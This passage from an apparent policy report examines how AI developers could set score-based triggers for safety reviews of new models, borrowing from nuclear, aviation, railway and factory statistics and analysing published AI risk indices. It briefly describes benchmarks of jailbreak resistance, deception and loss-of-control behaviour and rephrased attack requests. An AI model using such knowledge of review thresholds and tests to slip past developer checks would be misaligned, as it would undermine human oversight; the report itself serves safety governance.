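| Green | Continues its routine inspections |
| White | Checks that the operator has found the cause and is fixing it |
| Yellow | Also makes its own assessment of how far the problem extends |
| Red | Carries out a much broader inspection of the plant |

The NRC uses the score only to decide how closely to inspect a plant, and inspectors then work out what is wrong. It also combines the colours with other performance indicators and inspection findings, which can also trigger a closer inspection.

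Some failures are unsuitable for the index. NRC's *Mitigating System Performance Index* (2002), a draft from the pilot stage, left inspectors to judge cases where several components fail at once or from a common cause. Birnbaum importance is a poor guide to these cases because it measures the effect of one component while the others stay unchanged. Two backup generators may each have a modest weight because the other is available, but losing both could be disastrous. Similarly, if an AI model improves at several steps of an attack at once, a sum of separate weights would understate the change.

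Low weights can also lead people to stop collecting data. Revised guidance from NEI (2005) allowed operators to stop monitoring some circuit breakers for failures based on their Birnbaum values. This saves work, but the index will then not show whether those breakers begin to fail more often. An AI developer that drops a test because its weight is small takes the same risk, and the weight may be out of date.

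### Rules for changing a plant

NRC also has rules for changes that operators make deliberately, which are closer to a developer replacing model A with model B. One is Regulatory Guide 1.174, which NRC issued in 1998 and has since revised three times. It helps operators use risk estimates to support a change to the terms on which NRC licensed their plant.

The guide compares the increase in core damage frequency with the plant's existing level. Very small increases are generally acceptable at any plant. Somewhat larger ones are acceptable only if the plant's total risk is low. The NRC will not normally consider increases above a certain size. Operators must also show that the plant keeps its safety margins and several independent layers of protection.

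An AI developer could likewise consider both the level of a score and its change when deciding whether to require a review. Under a 5-point trigger, a rise from 35 to 39 and a rise from 85 to 89 are both too small to require one. If a score of 85 already indicates a serious capability, the developer could set a 2-point trigger at that level and keep the 5-point trigger for weaker models.

The guide also expects operators to track the combined effect of their changes, so that they can't divide a large increase into several acceptable ones. The same problem arises if a developer releases five models in a row, each 4 points above the last. If each model were compared only with its predecessor, the index would rise by 20 points without ever activating a 5-point trigger. Comparison with the reference model would activate it at the second release.

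Under a separate regulation, 10 CFR 50.59, the operator determines whether a change needs the NRC's approval by answering a list of questions rather than calculating an index. The questions include whether the change would more than minimally increase the frequency of an accident already covered in the plant's safety report, or create the possibility of a different type of accident. If any answer is "yes", the operator must ask for approval before making the change, regardless of improvements elsewhere.

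Under a similar rule for AI models, the developer would check each skill to see whether the new model is more than minimally better than the old one. Model B would need a review because of its 25-point gain in moving through a network. The rule's weakness is that almost every release would need a review, because new AI models usually improve at most things. Changes to a reactor are often minor, such as a replacement valve or a revised procedure. The need for a review would therefore depend mostly on what "minimally" means, and a developer would have to define it with a number for each test.

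### What AI developers lack

NRC has no long record of core damage accidents from which to fit its weights, but it can estimate the risk because it has data on the events that can lead to one. For example, the baseline for general transients at pressurised-water reactors comes from 228 events in 304 reactor-years. Only one loss of a DC bus occurred in the baseline period, but NRC knew that the period covered 1,282 reactor-years. Operators have to report such events, so NRC can count both the failures and the time in which they could have occurred.

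AI developers seldom know either number for a cyberattack. Without counts of attempts and failures, nobody can check whether estimates such as SaferAI's are too high or too low.

There is also no agreed accident model for AI. While preparing the MSPI, NRC compared its models in detail with the ones operators had built for their own plants, and both sides improved theirs. NRC's *RG 1.174* refers operators to guidance on whether a risk model is good enough to support a decision, and that guidance endorses a published engineering standard. An AI company that derived weights from its own model of cyberattacks would have no equivalent standard to meet, and outsiders would have few independent models to compare it with.

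Developers could narrow this gap by agreeing on a small set of attack routes, publishing their assumptions about each step, and pooling data from simulations and real incidents. But because attackers adapt to defences, developers would have to update the model much more often than the NRC updated its baselines.

Limits on individual components are easier to copy. The NRC sets them from the past frequency of each event, without using the accident model. An AI developer could use the ordinary variation in each test's results to decide how large a jump is too large to ignore. It would have to separate that variation from the steady improvement of new models, so an unusual jump would be harder to recognise than an unusual number of coolant leaks.

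## AI risk indices already published

Several organisations have published AI risk indices, although the field has no agreed accident model from which to derive their weights. Five of these indices show how far a developer could rely on such a score to decide when a model needs review.

Two of the published indices measure how models behave. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* announced a Risk Index that averages the results of six tests of hazardous behaviour. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le et al., 2026) presents the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, which uses 19 public benchmarks and has scores for 18 models.

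Concordia AI's Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform combines measures of models' capabilities and safety, while Epoch AI's cyber index covers only capability. The fifth index, built by RAND, a US research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a UK think tank, scores specialised biological software. Zakaria (2026) describes its design in *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*.

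| Index | What it scores | Scale | How it combines the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Center for AI Safety | Behaviour on six tests | 0–100, lower is safer | Plain average |
| EuroSafeAI | Behaviour on 19 benchmarks | 0–100, higher is safer | Average or worst case, with an optional term for capability |
| Concordia AI | Capability and safety in four areas | Higher is riskier | Joins a Capability Score and a Safety Score |
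| Global Risk Index | Capability, maturity and availability of biological tools | Three bands | Composite score |
| Epoch AI | Skill on about fifteen cyber benchmarks | Higher is more capable | Item response theory |

### What the averages contain

The Center for AI Safety uses six tests. The first measures how useful a model is at answering dual-use biology questions, whose answers can serve both medicine and weapons. The second measures how well the model resists jailbreaks, and the third compares its stated confidence with its accuracy on hard academic questions. The other three check whether it gives false answers under pressure, deceives people in text-based scenarios, and takes harmful actions in text adventure games.

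Each test has a sixth of the weight, so dishonest or harmful conduct accounts for half of the index, biology for a sixth, and hacking for none of it. If a model's score on the biology test rose from 0 to 100, the index would rise by about 17 points. An improvement of 50 points on overconfidence and another 50 on one of the text games would cancel that rise, even though knowing when it might be wrong doesn't make a model's advice on viruses any less dangerous.

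The index is better suited to comparing how models behave on the same tests, because the Center runs the tests itself instead of collecting developers' results. At launch, Claude Opus 4.5 had the lowest risk score, 33.6. The newsletter gives no margin of error, and the score doesn't correspond to any probability or amount of harm. Google's Gemini 3 Pro came first on the separate capability leaderboards for text and vision but ninth on the Risk Index, a difference that a single combined score would have hidden.

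The EuroSafeAI index groups its benchmarks under four risks from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Emmerson and colleagues linked each benchmark to a specific harm, then the harms to the four risks. They say reasonable experts could disagree about these links. The dashboard gives each company a score and one of fifteen grades, from F− to A+.

The overall scores match a plain average of the four risks. This produces a real example of the problem with models A and B:

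| Risk | xAI | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 65.4 | 62.8 |
| Cyber offence | 71.2 | 61.1 |
| Loss of control | 60.2 | 65.0 |
| Harmful manipulation | 41.4 | 48.1 |
| Overall | 59.6 | 59.3 |

xAI and Z.ai both get a C+, with overall scores 0.3 points apart, but xAI's models do 10 points better on cyber offence and Z.ai's do better on loss of control and manipulation. Readers can still see these differences, because the dashboard shows the four risks below the total and each one expands to show its benchmarks.

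### Average and worst case

Averages can also hide differences within a single test. Emmerson and colleagues first give the model 1,188 benchmark items in their original form. They leave those results out of the score because models may have seen public benchmarks in training. They then change the wording, tone or framing of the request, or ask the model to reconsider its answer. Finally, they place the request in a realistic scenario, with instructions, documents and an earlier conversation.

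The average view gives half of the weight to the scenario and half to the other four variations together. The worst-case view takes the model's lowest score on each item across all five, then averages those lows. It reduces the 18 models' scores by 14 to 37 points, and it separates some models that look almost identical on average:

| Model | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 72.4 | 35.8 |
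| Gemma 4 31B | 72.4 | 50.3 |
| Qwen 3.7 Flash | 72.3 | 49.3 |

Chance could easily move any of these averages by a couple of points, so the three models are effectively tied on the first measure. Llama is more than 13 points behind the others on the second. An attacker can reword a request until the model complies, so the worst case is more relevant to deliberate misuse.

Some of the drop is due to luck, however. Suppose a model has an independent 90% chance of answering safely under each of five variations. Its average score is 90, but it answers safely under all five on only 59% of the items (0.9⁵). A sixth variation would lower the worst-case score to 53 even though the model hadn't changed. To compare a new model with its reference model this way, a developer has to give both the same number of variations.

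Failures seem to cluster on the same items. Claude Sonnet 5 scored about 85 on the four variations and 91 on the scenarios. Its worst-case score was 73, but it would have been about 47 if every answer were an independent pass or fail. Reviewers can look for what the difficult items have in common.

The worst case is also sensitive to badly written variations. Emmerson and colleagues had a person compare 96 rewritten requests with the originals, and the reviewer judged that 83% tested the same harm. For manipulation, only half of the paraphrases and half of the tone changes did. If a faulty rewrite produces a model's lowest score on an item, that score becomes the item's worst-case result.

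Manipulation was also the risk on which the AI judges agreed least with human graders. Across all four risks, the two judges' agreement with the humans was 0.78 and 0.79, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement between two humans was 0.82. For manipulation, one judge's agreement fell to 0.66. The index gives this risk a quarter of the total weight, the same as risks with more reliable measurements.

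### Combining capability with safety

Both indices mainly measure what models tend to do. Concordia AI also measures their capabilities in cyber offence, biology, chemistry and loss of control. It gives models a Capability Score and a Safety Score, and its Risk Index is higher for models that are more capable and less safe.

Concordia's first report found that the record Risk Index had risen over the previous year by 31% for cyber offence, 38% for biology, 17% for chemistry and 50% for loss of control. The record is the highest index of any model released so far, so it can't fall, and a single capable but badly protected model can raise it. In the same period, the indices of the DeepSeek, Qwen and MiniMax families rose and then fell for cyber offence, biology and chemistry. The indices of the GPT and Claude families stayed low throughout. A government can use the record to see how risky the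 riskiest available model has become, but a developer deciding whether to review its own model would learn more from that model's change since its last review.

Such an index can rise because a model is more capable, which calls for new capability tests, or because its safeguards are weaker, which calls for repairing them. Concordia's individual test results help tell these cases apart. The most capable models clearly improved at cyber offence. In a year, the top score on a test of exploiting vulnerabilities rose from 55.4 to 91.7, and the top score on CyBench, a set of hacking challenges, rose from 25 to 40. In chemistry, knowledge and refusal rates both changed little, which fits the much smaller rise in the index. Safeguards probably explain much of the low risk of the GPT and Claude families, since only these two consistently scored above 80 on a test with 31 kinds of jailbreak.

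The later reports suggest that trends differ by area. Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* announced the report for the first quarter of 2026 under a headline about misuse safeguards improving while loss-of-control safety stagnated.

In July 2026, Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of the platform. According to an update the following month, risk indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a "key threshold". The first report showed much smaller increases, of 17% to 50%, but a new version of an index may use new tests or a new formula. Anyone comparing the two reports should first check that the same version produced both sets of scores, because a change of method could account for part of the rise.

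The EuroSafeAI dashboard lets readers decide how much capability should count. Its formula is a weighted geometric mean:

Score = s^(1 − w) × (100 − c)^w

Here s is the model's safety score and c is its general capability, taken from an index by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The reader sets w with a slider that runs from 0, where only safety counts, to 1, where only capability counts. At w = 1, the least capable model ranks first whatever its safety score.

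Suppose one model has a safety score of 88 and a capability score of 50, and another has scores of 60 and 15. The first model scores higher at w = 0, 88 to 60, but the second scores higher at w = 0.5, 71 to 66. The order reverses at about w = 0.42, and the tests can't establish whether w should be above or below that value.

The slider is a good way to show readers how much a ranking depends on this choice. But the combined score would make a poor trigger for review, because better safety can cancel out a rise in capability. At w = 0.5, a model with a safety score of 60 and a capability score of 20 has a combined score of 69, and so does a successor with a safety score of 80 and a capability score of 40. Also, c measures general ability, so it may barely change when a model improves at one dangerous skill.

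### Availability

The Global Risk Index scores AI tools that work directly with data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. According to Zakaria, the researchers found 1,131 tools in eight categories and selected 57 to assess. They scored each tool's misuse-relevant capabilities, maturity and availability, and combined these into a composite score.

Availability matters because a powerful program that only one laboratory can run may pose less risk than a slightly weaker one that anyone can download. Zakaria points out that developers can't recall an open-source tool after releasing it. More than 60% of the tools in the highest band were open source.

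An index that includes availability can rise suddenly without any change in capability, for example when a laboratory posts its code online. The increase in risk is real, but a trigger based only on capability tests would miss it. The same applies when the developer of a general-purpose model releases its weights, the numbers others need to run and modify it.

But counting availability can make a dangerous tool look less urgent before its release. Suppose a tool scores 90 for capability and 10 for availability, and the index is the average of the two, 50. Once the developer publishes the tool, its availability and the index both rise to 90, but by then it is too late for a review to prevent the release. A developer should therefore score an unreleased tool on the availability it will have after release, or look at its capability score separately.

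An index that scores tools one at a time also misses what they can do together. Zakaria warns that the risk changes fundamentally when someone connects a biological tool to a general-purpose AI system that can plan and reason. A new general-purpose system could make an old tool much easier for a novice to use without changing the tool's score. Reviewers would need to reconsider old tools when such systems appear, as well as when the tools change.

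The index does not disclose which tools it assessed, as Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues note in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard*. Outsiders therefore can't check the individual scores. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since a public list of the most dangerous tools could help people who want to misuse them. But it also prevents developers and independent biologists from disputing a particular rating, and outsiders can't tell whether a later change in the totals comes from new tools or from a reassessment of old ones. Letting a few independent experts see the names and recalculate the scores would reduce this problem without publishing the list.

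### Measuring a jump against the trend

A trigger for AI models has to distinguish an unusual jump from the steady improvement of new models. Of the five indices, Epoch AI's comes closest to doing this. Epoch plotted models' cyber scores against their release dates, fitted a line to the results since early 2025 and measured how far Claude Mythos Preview was above it. The calculation works like this:

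Months ahead = (model's score − score expected on that date) / expected monthly rise

If scores normally rise by 2 points a month and a new model is 14 points above the trend line, it is seven months ahead. Seven months was Epoch's best estimate for Mythos Preview, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best estimate was two to three months. The evidence that Mythos Preview was ahead of the trend is strong, because even the bottom of its interval is well above zero, but the size of its lead is much less certain.

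The lead also depends on which version of Mythos Preview the testers used. An early version scored close to GPT-5.5, while the version Anthropic gave to selected organisations in April 2026 was much stronger. Epoch AI thinks this partly explains why some commentators saw little difference between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If a developer tested only an early version, a trigger could miss an improvement made before release.

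Much of the improvement came from two tests of exploit building, a set of simulated networks and a test of stealing from smart contracts (programs that control cryptocurrency). Mythos Preview had almost reached the maximum score on two older benchmarks. The index counts the UK AI Security Institute's hacking challenges as four benchmarks, one for each level of difficulty. This helps to compare weak models with strong ones, but any flaw common to the Institute's challenges would affect all four benchmarks.

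The evidence on finding flaws, which the index barely covers, is more mixed. When the maintainers of curl, a heavily checked piece of software, used Mythos Preview to look for flaws, it found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it found more advanced problems than earlier tools had. Curl is a single, unusually hard case, but Epoch AI also concluded that earlier models were already very good at finding vulnerabilities. It thought the new model's advantages at this task were probably fewer false positives and better judgments of severity. Neither would necessarily show up in the index.

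Measuring models only against a trend can miss a steady rise in capability. If scores rise by 2 points a month and every new model is exactly on the trend line, each is zero months ahead, but after a year the newest model scores 24 points higher. A developer therefore also needs to compare each model with its reference model. It should be careful about redrawing the line after every release, because a series of large jumps would make the line steeper and the next large jump would look normal.

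### From a score to an action

The Global Risk Index has the clearest link between a score and an action. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* gives the number of tools in the top two bands, and Zakaria gives the action for each band:

| Band | Tools | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 13 | Recommended |
| Amber | 15 | Consider, case by case |
| The rest | 29 | None required immediately |

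The purpose is to choose which tools need a deeper assessment, which is the least demanding of the three uses of a score. But these thresholds apply to the level of a score, so a tool can change a lot without leaving its band. The same is true of the threshold in the headline of Concordia AI's August update. Neither the Center for AI Safety's newsletter nor Epoch AI's analysis ties a score to a required action, and Emmerson and colleagues say their dashboard is for inspecting evidence, not for certifying models as safe. None of the five indices appears to require a review when a score changes by a stated amount.

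People who act on a score also need to know its limits. Emmerson and colleagues asked 21 people to explore their dashboard and then rate 13 statements about it. Twenty agreed that they understood what the score represented, but only ten agreed that they understood what it did not represent. Fourteen agreed with the statement about how the weights worked. The study used a small convenience sample, and people may overestimate their own understanding. Even so, a notice that a model's index has risen by 5 points should probably also name the component that moved and any important skill that nobody tested.

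RAND is now building an observatory to follow the Global Risk Index, because existing assessments of biological tools are "mostly static and descriptive". The observatory will eventually search the web automatically for new tools and use a specialised language model to analyse their technical descriptions and help select which ones experts should examine. Governments will get early alerts about new high-risk capabilities and more detailed results than the public. A separate calculator will let developers enter a tool's characteristics and estimate its risk, though RAND says the result won't be a safety certificate.

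RAND has not said how large a change must be to trigger an alert. A new tool could trigger one by landing in the red band, but for an update to an existing tool, RAND would need a rule about which earlier version to compare it with. The automated screening could also miss changes, because a tool that the language model wrongly screens out may never reach an expert. RAND could estimate how often this happens by having experts examine a random sample of the rejected tools.

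## Designing a rule that triggers review

To design a change trigger, a developer has to specify what to monitor, which earlier model to compare against, how large a change triggers a review, and what the review must do.

### The parts of the rule

The developer can watch the index, its components or the trend, and each responds to different changes. If a new model gains 6 points on each of the four cyber skills, its index rises by 6 and activates a 5-point trigger, but no skill comes near the 20-point gain needed for an override. With equal weights, model B activates only the override. A trend-based trigger responds when progress speeds up, but not when it is steady. Watching both the index and the components takes almost no extra work, since the developer already has the scores. Hospitals use a similar pair of rules for patients' vital signs.

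Each new model should be compared with the last model that had a full review. Comparing it with the previous release allows slow drift, as the figures below show. If the comparison is with a fixed old model, every release will activate the trigger once new models are 5 points above it. Only a full review should change the reference model. If a quick check were enough, the developer could raise the reference point without anyone having looked closely at the new model.

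The size of the change that triggers a review depends on how noisy the tests are and how serious a mistake would be.

The review should first establish whether the change is real. Testers rerun the tests on both models with the same harness and read a sample of the transcripts. If the change is real, experts assess whether it would help an attacker, starting with the skill that changed most. They may need to simulate the whole attack. They then record their conclusion, even if they find nothing, and the new model becomes the reference.

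The deadline should run from the day the scores arrive, not from the planned release date. A model can cause harm before anyone outside the company uses it, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. A developer might allow three days for the rerun and three weeks for the whole review, and restrict internal use of the model in the meantime.

The reviewers also need the power to delay a release. The safest default is to hold the release until they finish, even if they miss the deadline, because otherwise a company in a hurry could let the time run out. If an executive can lift the hold, the rule should name that person and require a written reason.

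Aviation's rules are looser. ICAO's *Safety Management Manual* (2018), from the UN agency for civil aviation, defines a trigger as a set value of a safety indicator that starts a required action, such as an evaluation. But it adds that decision makers can then take remedial action "or not, depending on the circumstances". An airline that decides wrongly can change its procedures later, but a developer can't take back a model's weights after publishing them.

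### How often the rule would be wrong

Test scores vary by chance, which causes both false alarms and missed changes. Suppose that each component score has a standard error of 4 points, roughly what a test with 150 pass-or-fail tasks gives for a model that passes half of them. If the errors are independent, the standard error of a change in the index is:

√2 × 4 × √(w₁² + w₂² + w₃² + w₄²)

The √2 is there because both models' scores contain errors. With equal weights, the standard error is 2.83 points. A 5-point rise is 1.77 standard errors, and chance alone produces a rise at least that large in about 4% of comparisons. The swing weights from earlier (0.1, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.2) raise the standard error to 3.30 points and the false alarm rate to about 6.5% of comparisons, because half of the index depends on a single test.

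Suppose the scores in the running example are the models' true abilities. With the swing weights, B's true rise is 8.5 points, and the trigger misses it whenever chance lowers the measured rise below 5. The single-component override applies to one test at a time, so the standard error of the change is √2 × 4, or 5.66.

| Rule | False alarms when nothing has changed | Chance of missing B |
|---|---|---|
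| Equal-weight index rises by 5 | 4% | 96% |
| Swing-weight index rises by 5 | 6.5% | 14% |
| Any component rises by 20 | 0.1% | 19% |
| Swing-weight index rises by 5 or any component rises by 20 | 6.5% | 11% |

The equal-weight index's true change for B is zero, so it triggers review only by chance. The override almost never gives a false alarm, but it misses B about one time in five. Combining it with the swing-weight index helps less than one might expect because both rules depend heavily on the same network test, and an unlucky result on that test tends to make both miss B.

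An override on a single component has to be much larger than a trigger on an average. Lowering the override to 10 points would give a false alarm in about 15% of comparisons, because any of the four noisy scores can set it off.

These rates are for one index and one release. A developer with similar equal-weight indices for four risk areas and six releases a year makes 24 comparisons and should expect about one false alarm a year. The rates also apply only when errors on different tests are unrelated. If the errors had a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because one change to the harness affected every test, false alarms on the equal-weight index would rise from 4% to 13%.

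Using more tasks reduces both false alarms and misses. With four times as many tasks, the standard error of each score falls from 4 points to 2, and the swing-weight trigger gives a false alarm in about 0.1% of comparisons and misses B about 2% of the time.

Developers can do less testing by setting a low trigger and repeating the tests only when it fires. Suppose a full review requires the swing-weight index to rise by at least 2 points in the first comparison and by at least 2 points when testers rerun everything on both models. If nothing has changed, 27% of comparisons need the rerun, but only about 7% lead to a full review. The chance of missing B falls to about 5%. Compared with a single 5-point trigger, this rule leads to roughly the same number of unnecessary reviews and misses B about a third as often.

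### Setting the trigger from the costs

Whether a 14% chance of a miss is acceptable depends on what a miss costs. We can work out the best trigger for a simple case in which a new model has either not changed or has truly risen by d points. Let p be the probability that it has risen, s the standard error of the change, and m the cost of a miss divided by the cost of a review. The trigger with the lowest expected cost is:

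Trigger = d/2 + (s²/d) × ln[(1 − p) / (p × (m − 1))]

The first term is the midpoint between no change and the real change, where false alarms and misses are equally likely. The second term moves the trigger up if real changes are rare and down if misses are expensive. (The formula has m − 1 because the developer also has to pay for a review when it detects a real change.) With the swing weights, d is 8.5 and s is 3.30. If one release in ten has really changed, the results are:

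| Cost of a miss, in reviews | Best trigger | False alarms | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.1 points | 2% | 33% |
| 10 | 4.3 points | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | 1.2 points | 36% | 1% |

A developer who picks a 5-point trigger without doing this calculation is acting as if a miss is only about six times as bad as a review. That is hard to defend if the miss could contribute to a major cyberattack. If a miss is more than about 250 times as bad as a review, the best trigger is below zero, so the developer should review a new model even if its index hasn't risen.

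A serious objection to using a trigger for the worst harms is that these harms far outweigh a few weeks of experts' time, so developers should review every release. The best answer is that the experts are scarce, so an unnecessary review may delay a necessary one. A developer that can review only a third of its releases could set the trigger so that about a third of them activate it, then publish the resulting miss rate so that readers can see how much the shortage of reviewers reduces safety.

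The harm counted for a miss should also be limited to what a review would have prevented. If reviewers would recognise the danger half the time, m is half as large. Nobody can estimate m precisely, but the formula uses its logarithm, so a tenfold error moves the trigger by only about 3 points.

### Drift and the reference model

A developer that compares each model only with the one before can miss a large total rise, just as a series of small changes to a reactor can add up to a large one. If model A scores 35 on the index and each of the next four releases adds 3 points, their scores are 38, 41, 44 and 47. A 5-point trigger never fires when each release is compared with the previous one. When releases are compared with A, it fires at the second, which is 6 points above A. If that release passes its review and becomes the new reference, the trigger fires again at the fourth.

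Test errors make these outcomes uncertain. With equal weights, a true rise of 3 points has about a 24% chance of appearing as 5 or more, so comparing neighbouring releases might catch the drift by luck. Comparing with A has a 64% chance of triggering review at the second release and, if nobody has reset the reference, a 92% chance at the third. The rule can therefore trigger review a release late, but it is more likely to catch the drift as the drift grows.

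The reference model's error doesn't shrink this way. If A's index came out 3 points too high by chance, every later comparison with that result understates the rise by 3 points. A developer should therefore test the reference model more thoroughly than the others. If its error were negligible, the false-alarm rate with equal weights would fall from 4% to 0.6%. The developer also has to keep the reference model usable for new tests.

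### Control charts

Factories used statistical triggers long before AI developers did. On a control chart, an inspector plots a measurement from each sample, such as the width of a part. A centre line marks the average when the process is working normally, and upper and lower limits mark how far the measurement usually varies by chance. When a point falls outside the limits, staff look for the cause.

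A control chart's limits are usually three standard deviations from the average. If the measurements follow a normal distribution, a point will fall above the upper limit by chance 0.135% of the time. *What are Control Charts?*, from the US standards institute NIST, calls the customary false-alarm risk of about two in a thousand "purely arbitrary", because managers could choose to accept more false alarms.

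Assuming a normal distribution can also be a mistake. In a NIST example with an expected count of 0.8, the count exceeds the upper limit by chance 0.9% of the time. A very hard hacking test on which a model succeeds about once per run would probably behave similarly, so a three-standard-deviation limit would give several times as many false alarms as the developer expected.

A basic control chart looks at each point separately, so it is slow to detect small shifts. The cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up departures from the average instead:

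Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k), where yᵢ = (xᵢ − μ) / σ

Here xᵢ is the latest score, μ is the normal average and σ is the standard deviation. The allowance k, usually half the shift the user wants to detect, stops small random departures from building up. The chart signals when C exceeds a limit, h. Common choices are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

An exponentially weighted moving average, or EWMA, gives the most weight to the latest score and steadily less to older ones:

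zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁

Upper limit = μ + Lσ × √{[λ / (2 − λ)] × [1 − (1 − λ)²ⁱ]}

A larger λ makes the average follow the latest score more closely and reduces the influence of earlier scores. L sets the width of the limits.

Here are both methods applied to the four drifting releases. The average is A's 35, which we treat as exact, and σ is 2, the standard error of an equal-weight index. The EWMA uses λ = 0.2 and L = 2.938.

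| Release | Index | CUSUM (limit 5) | EWMA | EWMA limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 1.0 | 35.6 | 36.2 |
| 2 | 41 | 3.5 | **36.7** | 36.5 |
| 3 | 44 | **7.5** | 38.1 | 36.7 |
| 4 | 47 | **13.0** | 39.9 | 36.8 |

The EWMA signals at the second release and the CUSUM at the third. A basic chart would also signal at the third, because its limit is 41 and the second release reaches that limit without exceeding it. None of the three signals earlier here than a 5-point comparison with the reference model.

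Their advantage appears in long series. *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a textbook chapter on monitoring, gives the average number of points before each chart signals:

| Chart | Nothing has changed | Shift of 1 standard deviation | Shift of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, with limits at 3 | 370 | 44 | 2.0 |
| CUSUM | 465 | 10 | 2.6 |
| EWMA | 465 | 10 | 2.4 |

The CUSUM and EWMA detect the small shift about four times as fast, with fewer false alarms. Collecting ten points takes two and a half hours in a factory that measures a part every 15 minutes, but two and a half years for a developer with four releases a year.

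Starting the CUSUM at h/2 instead of zero suits short series. A factory can do this after repairing a machine, in case the repair didn't work. It reduces the average delay in detecting the small shift from 10.4 points to 6.4, while the average gap between false alarms falls only from 465 points to 430. In the drift example, starting at 2.5 would make the CUSUM signal at the second release.

### Too few releases to set the limits

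The calculations above assume that the developer knows the average and standard deviation. According to the chapter, the standard way to estimate them is to take 25 groups of four or five measurements while the process is stable. Even then, the estimated standard deviation is too low about half the time, which makes the limits too narrow and increases false alarms. At four releases a year, even 25 single measurements would take more than six years, and most of the tests would be out of date before then.

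Developers can solve part of this problem by running the same model many times. Twenty-five runs of model A would show how much its scores vary by chance, without waiting for new releases. But they wouldn't show how much scores normally change from one release to the next. Unlike a factory process, a series of AI models has no stable average, because developers are trying to improve on each model with the next.

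In aviation, where people set limits from short histories, ICAO's manual describes setting alert levels at one and two standard deviations above the mean of an indicator's past values. A more volatile history produces higher alert levels, which allow larger increases before an alert. Each level can correspond to a more senior decision maker and more urgent action, and this would be sensible for AI developers too.

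An earlier edition gave a fuller rule in its chapter *Safety Management Systems (SMS)*. An alert is due if one point is more than three standard deviations above the previous year's average, two consecutive points are more than two above it, or three consecutive points are more than one above it. In the chapter's example, an invented airline has an average of 0.21 incidents per 1,000 flight hours and a standard deviation of 0.18, so the lines marking one, two and three standard deviations above the average are at 0.39, 0.56 and 0.73. In March the airline has two incidents, a rate of 0.57. That is above the middle line, but the next month's rate is zero, so there is no alert. Incidents are so few that one more in March would have raised the rate to 0.86 and triggered an alert at once.

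ICAO's *Alert levels calculation* uses an even shorter history, with yearly rates of 3.5, 2.5, 3.5 and 2.5. The mean is 3 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so the alert levels are 3.5, 4 and 4.5. The arithmetic is right, but four values are too few to estimate the true spread well. If the rates are normally distributed, the data are consistent with a true standard deviation anywhere from about 0.3 to 2.2. The next year's rate would exceed a top alert level set this way by chance about 5% of the time, instead of the 0.135% that three standard deviations normally implies. A developer that set limits from its last four releases would have the same problem.

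Resetting the limits every year also lets slow drift go undetected. If each year's limits are based on the previous year's data, a slowly rising rate raises the limits too. This is the same mistake as comparing each model only with the previous release.

ICAO acknowledges these weaknesses. According to its manual, triggers work best with ample data, were designed for purely technical systems such as aircraft engines, and are "arguably less relevant" where people and technology interact. ICAO does not require a trigger level for every safety indicator. Regulators still use the method. For example, the Tanzania Civil Aviation Authority's *Safety Performance Indicators* (2025) includes a table of alert-level criteria for airlines.

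The simple comparison with a reference model seems the better main rule for a developer that releases a few models a year. It needs an estimate of test error, which repeated runs can provide, but not a long history of results. A CUSUM could run alongside it to catch small rises that persist over many releases.

### Triggers that need no score

Some changes warrant a review before anyone has a score, or when the existing tests are unlikely to measure them. For example, a developer might give a model control of a web browser or let it work for days without supervision. The index could stay the same only because testers ran the old tests in the old harness.

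European railways have a rule for changes like this, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013), which applies when a company makes a technical, operational or organisational change to the railway system. If no national rule defines which changes are significant, the company first considers whether the change could affect safety. If it could, experts judge its significance by six criteria: how bad a failure could be, how novel the change is, how complex it is, whether the company can monitor it, whether the company can reverse it, and how it adds to earlier changes.

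If the change isn't significant, the company uses its own safety method and keeps a record justifying the decision. If it is significant, the company must follow the regulation's full process for assessing and managing risk, which involves an independent assessor. Some significant changes also need action from the national safety authority, such as a new vehicle authorisation.

The criterion on earlier changes deals with drift without using numbers. The company has to judge whether all safety-related changes to the same part of the railway since the last full assessment, or since the regulation took effect, whichever is later, add up to a significant change. The last full assessment serves the same purpose as the reference model. An AI developer could likewise keep a list of everything it has changed since the last full review, such as new tools, longer working time and looser safeguards,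 and assess those changes together at each release.

The other criteria also apply to AI with little change. Publishing a model's weights would be significant because nobody can reverse it. A new training method might be significant because it is novel, even if the first test results look ordinary. A developer could also add a criterion for training compute, which Koessler and colleagues recommend as an initial filter.

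The rule's main weakness is that the company proposing the change also judges whether it is significant. A railway company that wants to avoid a full assessment has a reason to call the change insignificant, and an AI developer with a launch date would too. Words like "novel" and "complex" leave more room for this than a 5-point trigger does. But a score only covers skills that someone thought to test.

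The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025) on banks' internal risk models sets out how banks must categorise a change by its importance, and for some changes they must also measure its effect on a ratio. A developer could similarly require a review if either the scores or the list of changes triggers one. An outside reviewer could then re-examine a random sample of the changes the developer judged insignificant, to see how often it was wrong.

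## Hospitals, trucking and contaminated land: how scored triggers have performed

British hospitals, the US trucking regulator and the US Environmental Protection Agency all use scores to decide who or what to examine more closely. The hospitals and the trucking regulator can check their scores against later deaths and crashes, which are common enough to allow the comparison. All three act when a score reaches a certain level rather than when it changes by a certain amount, but their experience with overrides, weights and cut-offs is relevant to both kinds of trigger.

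### The National Early Warning Score

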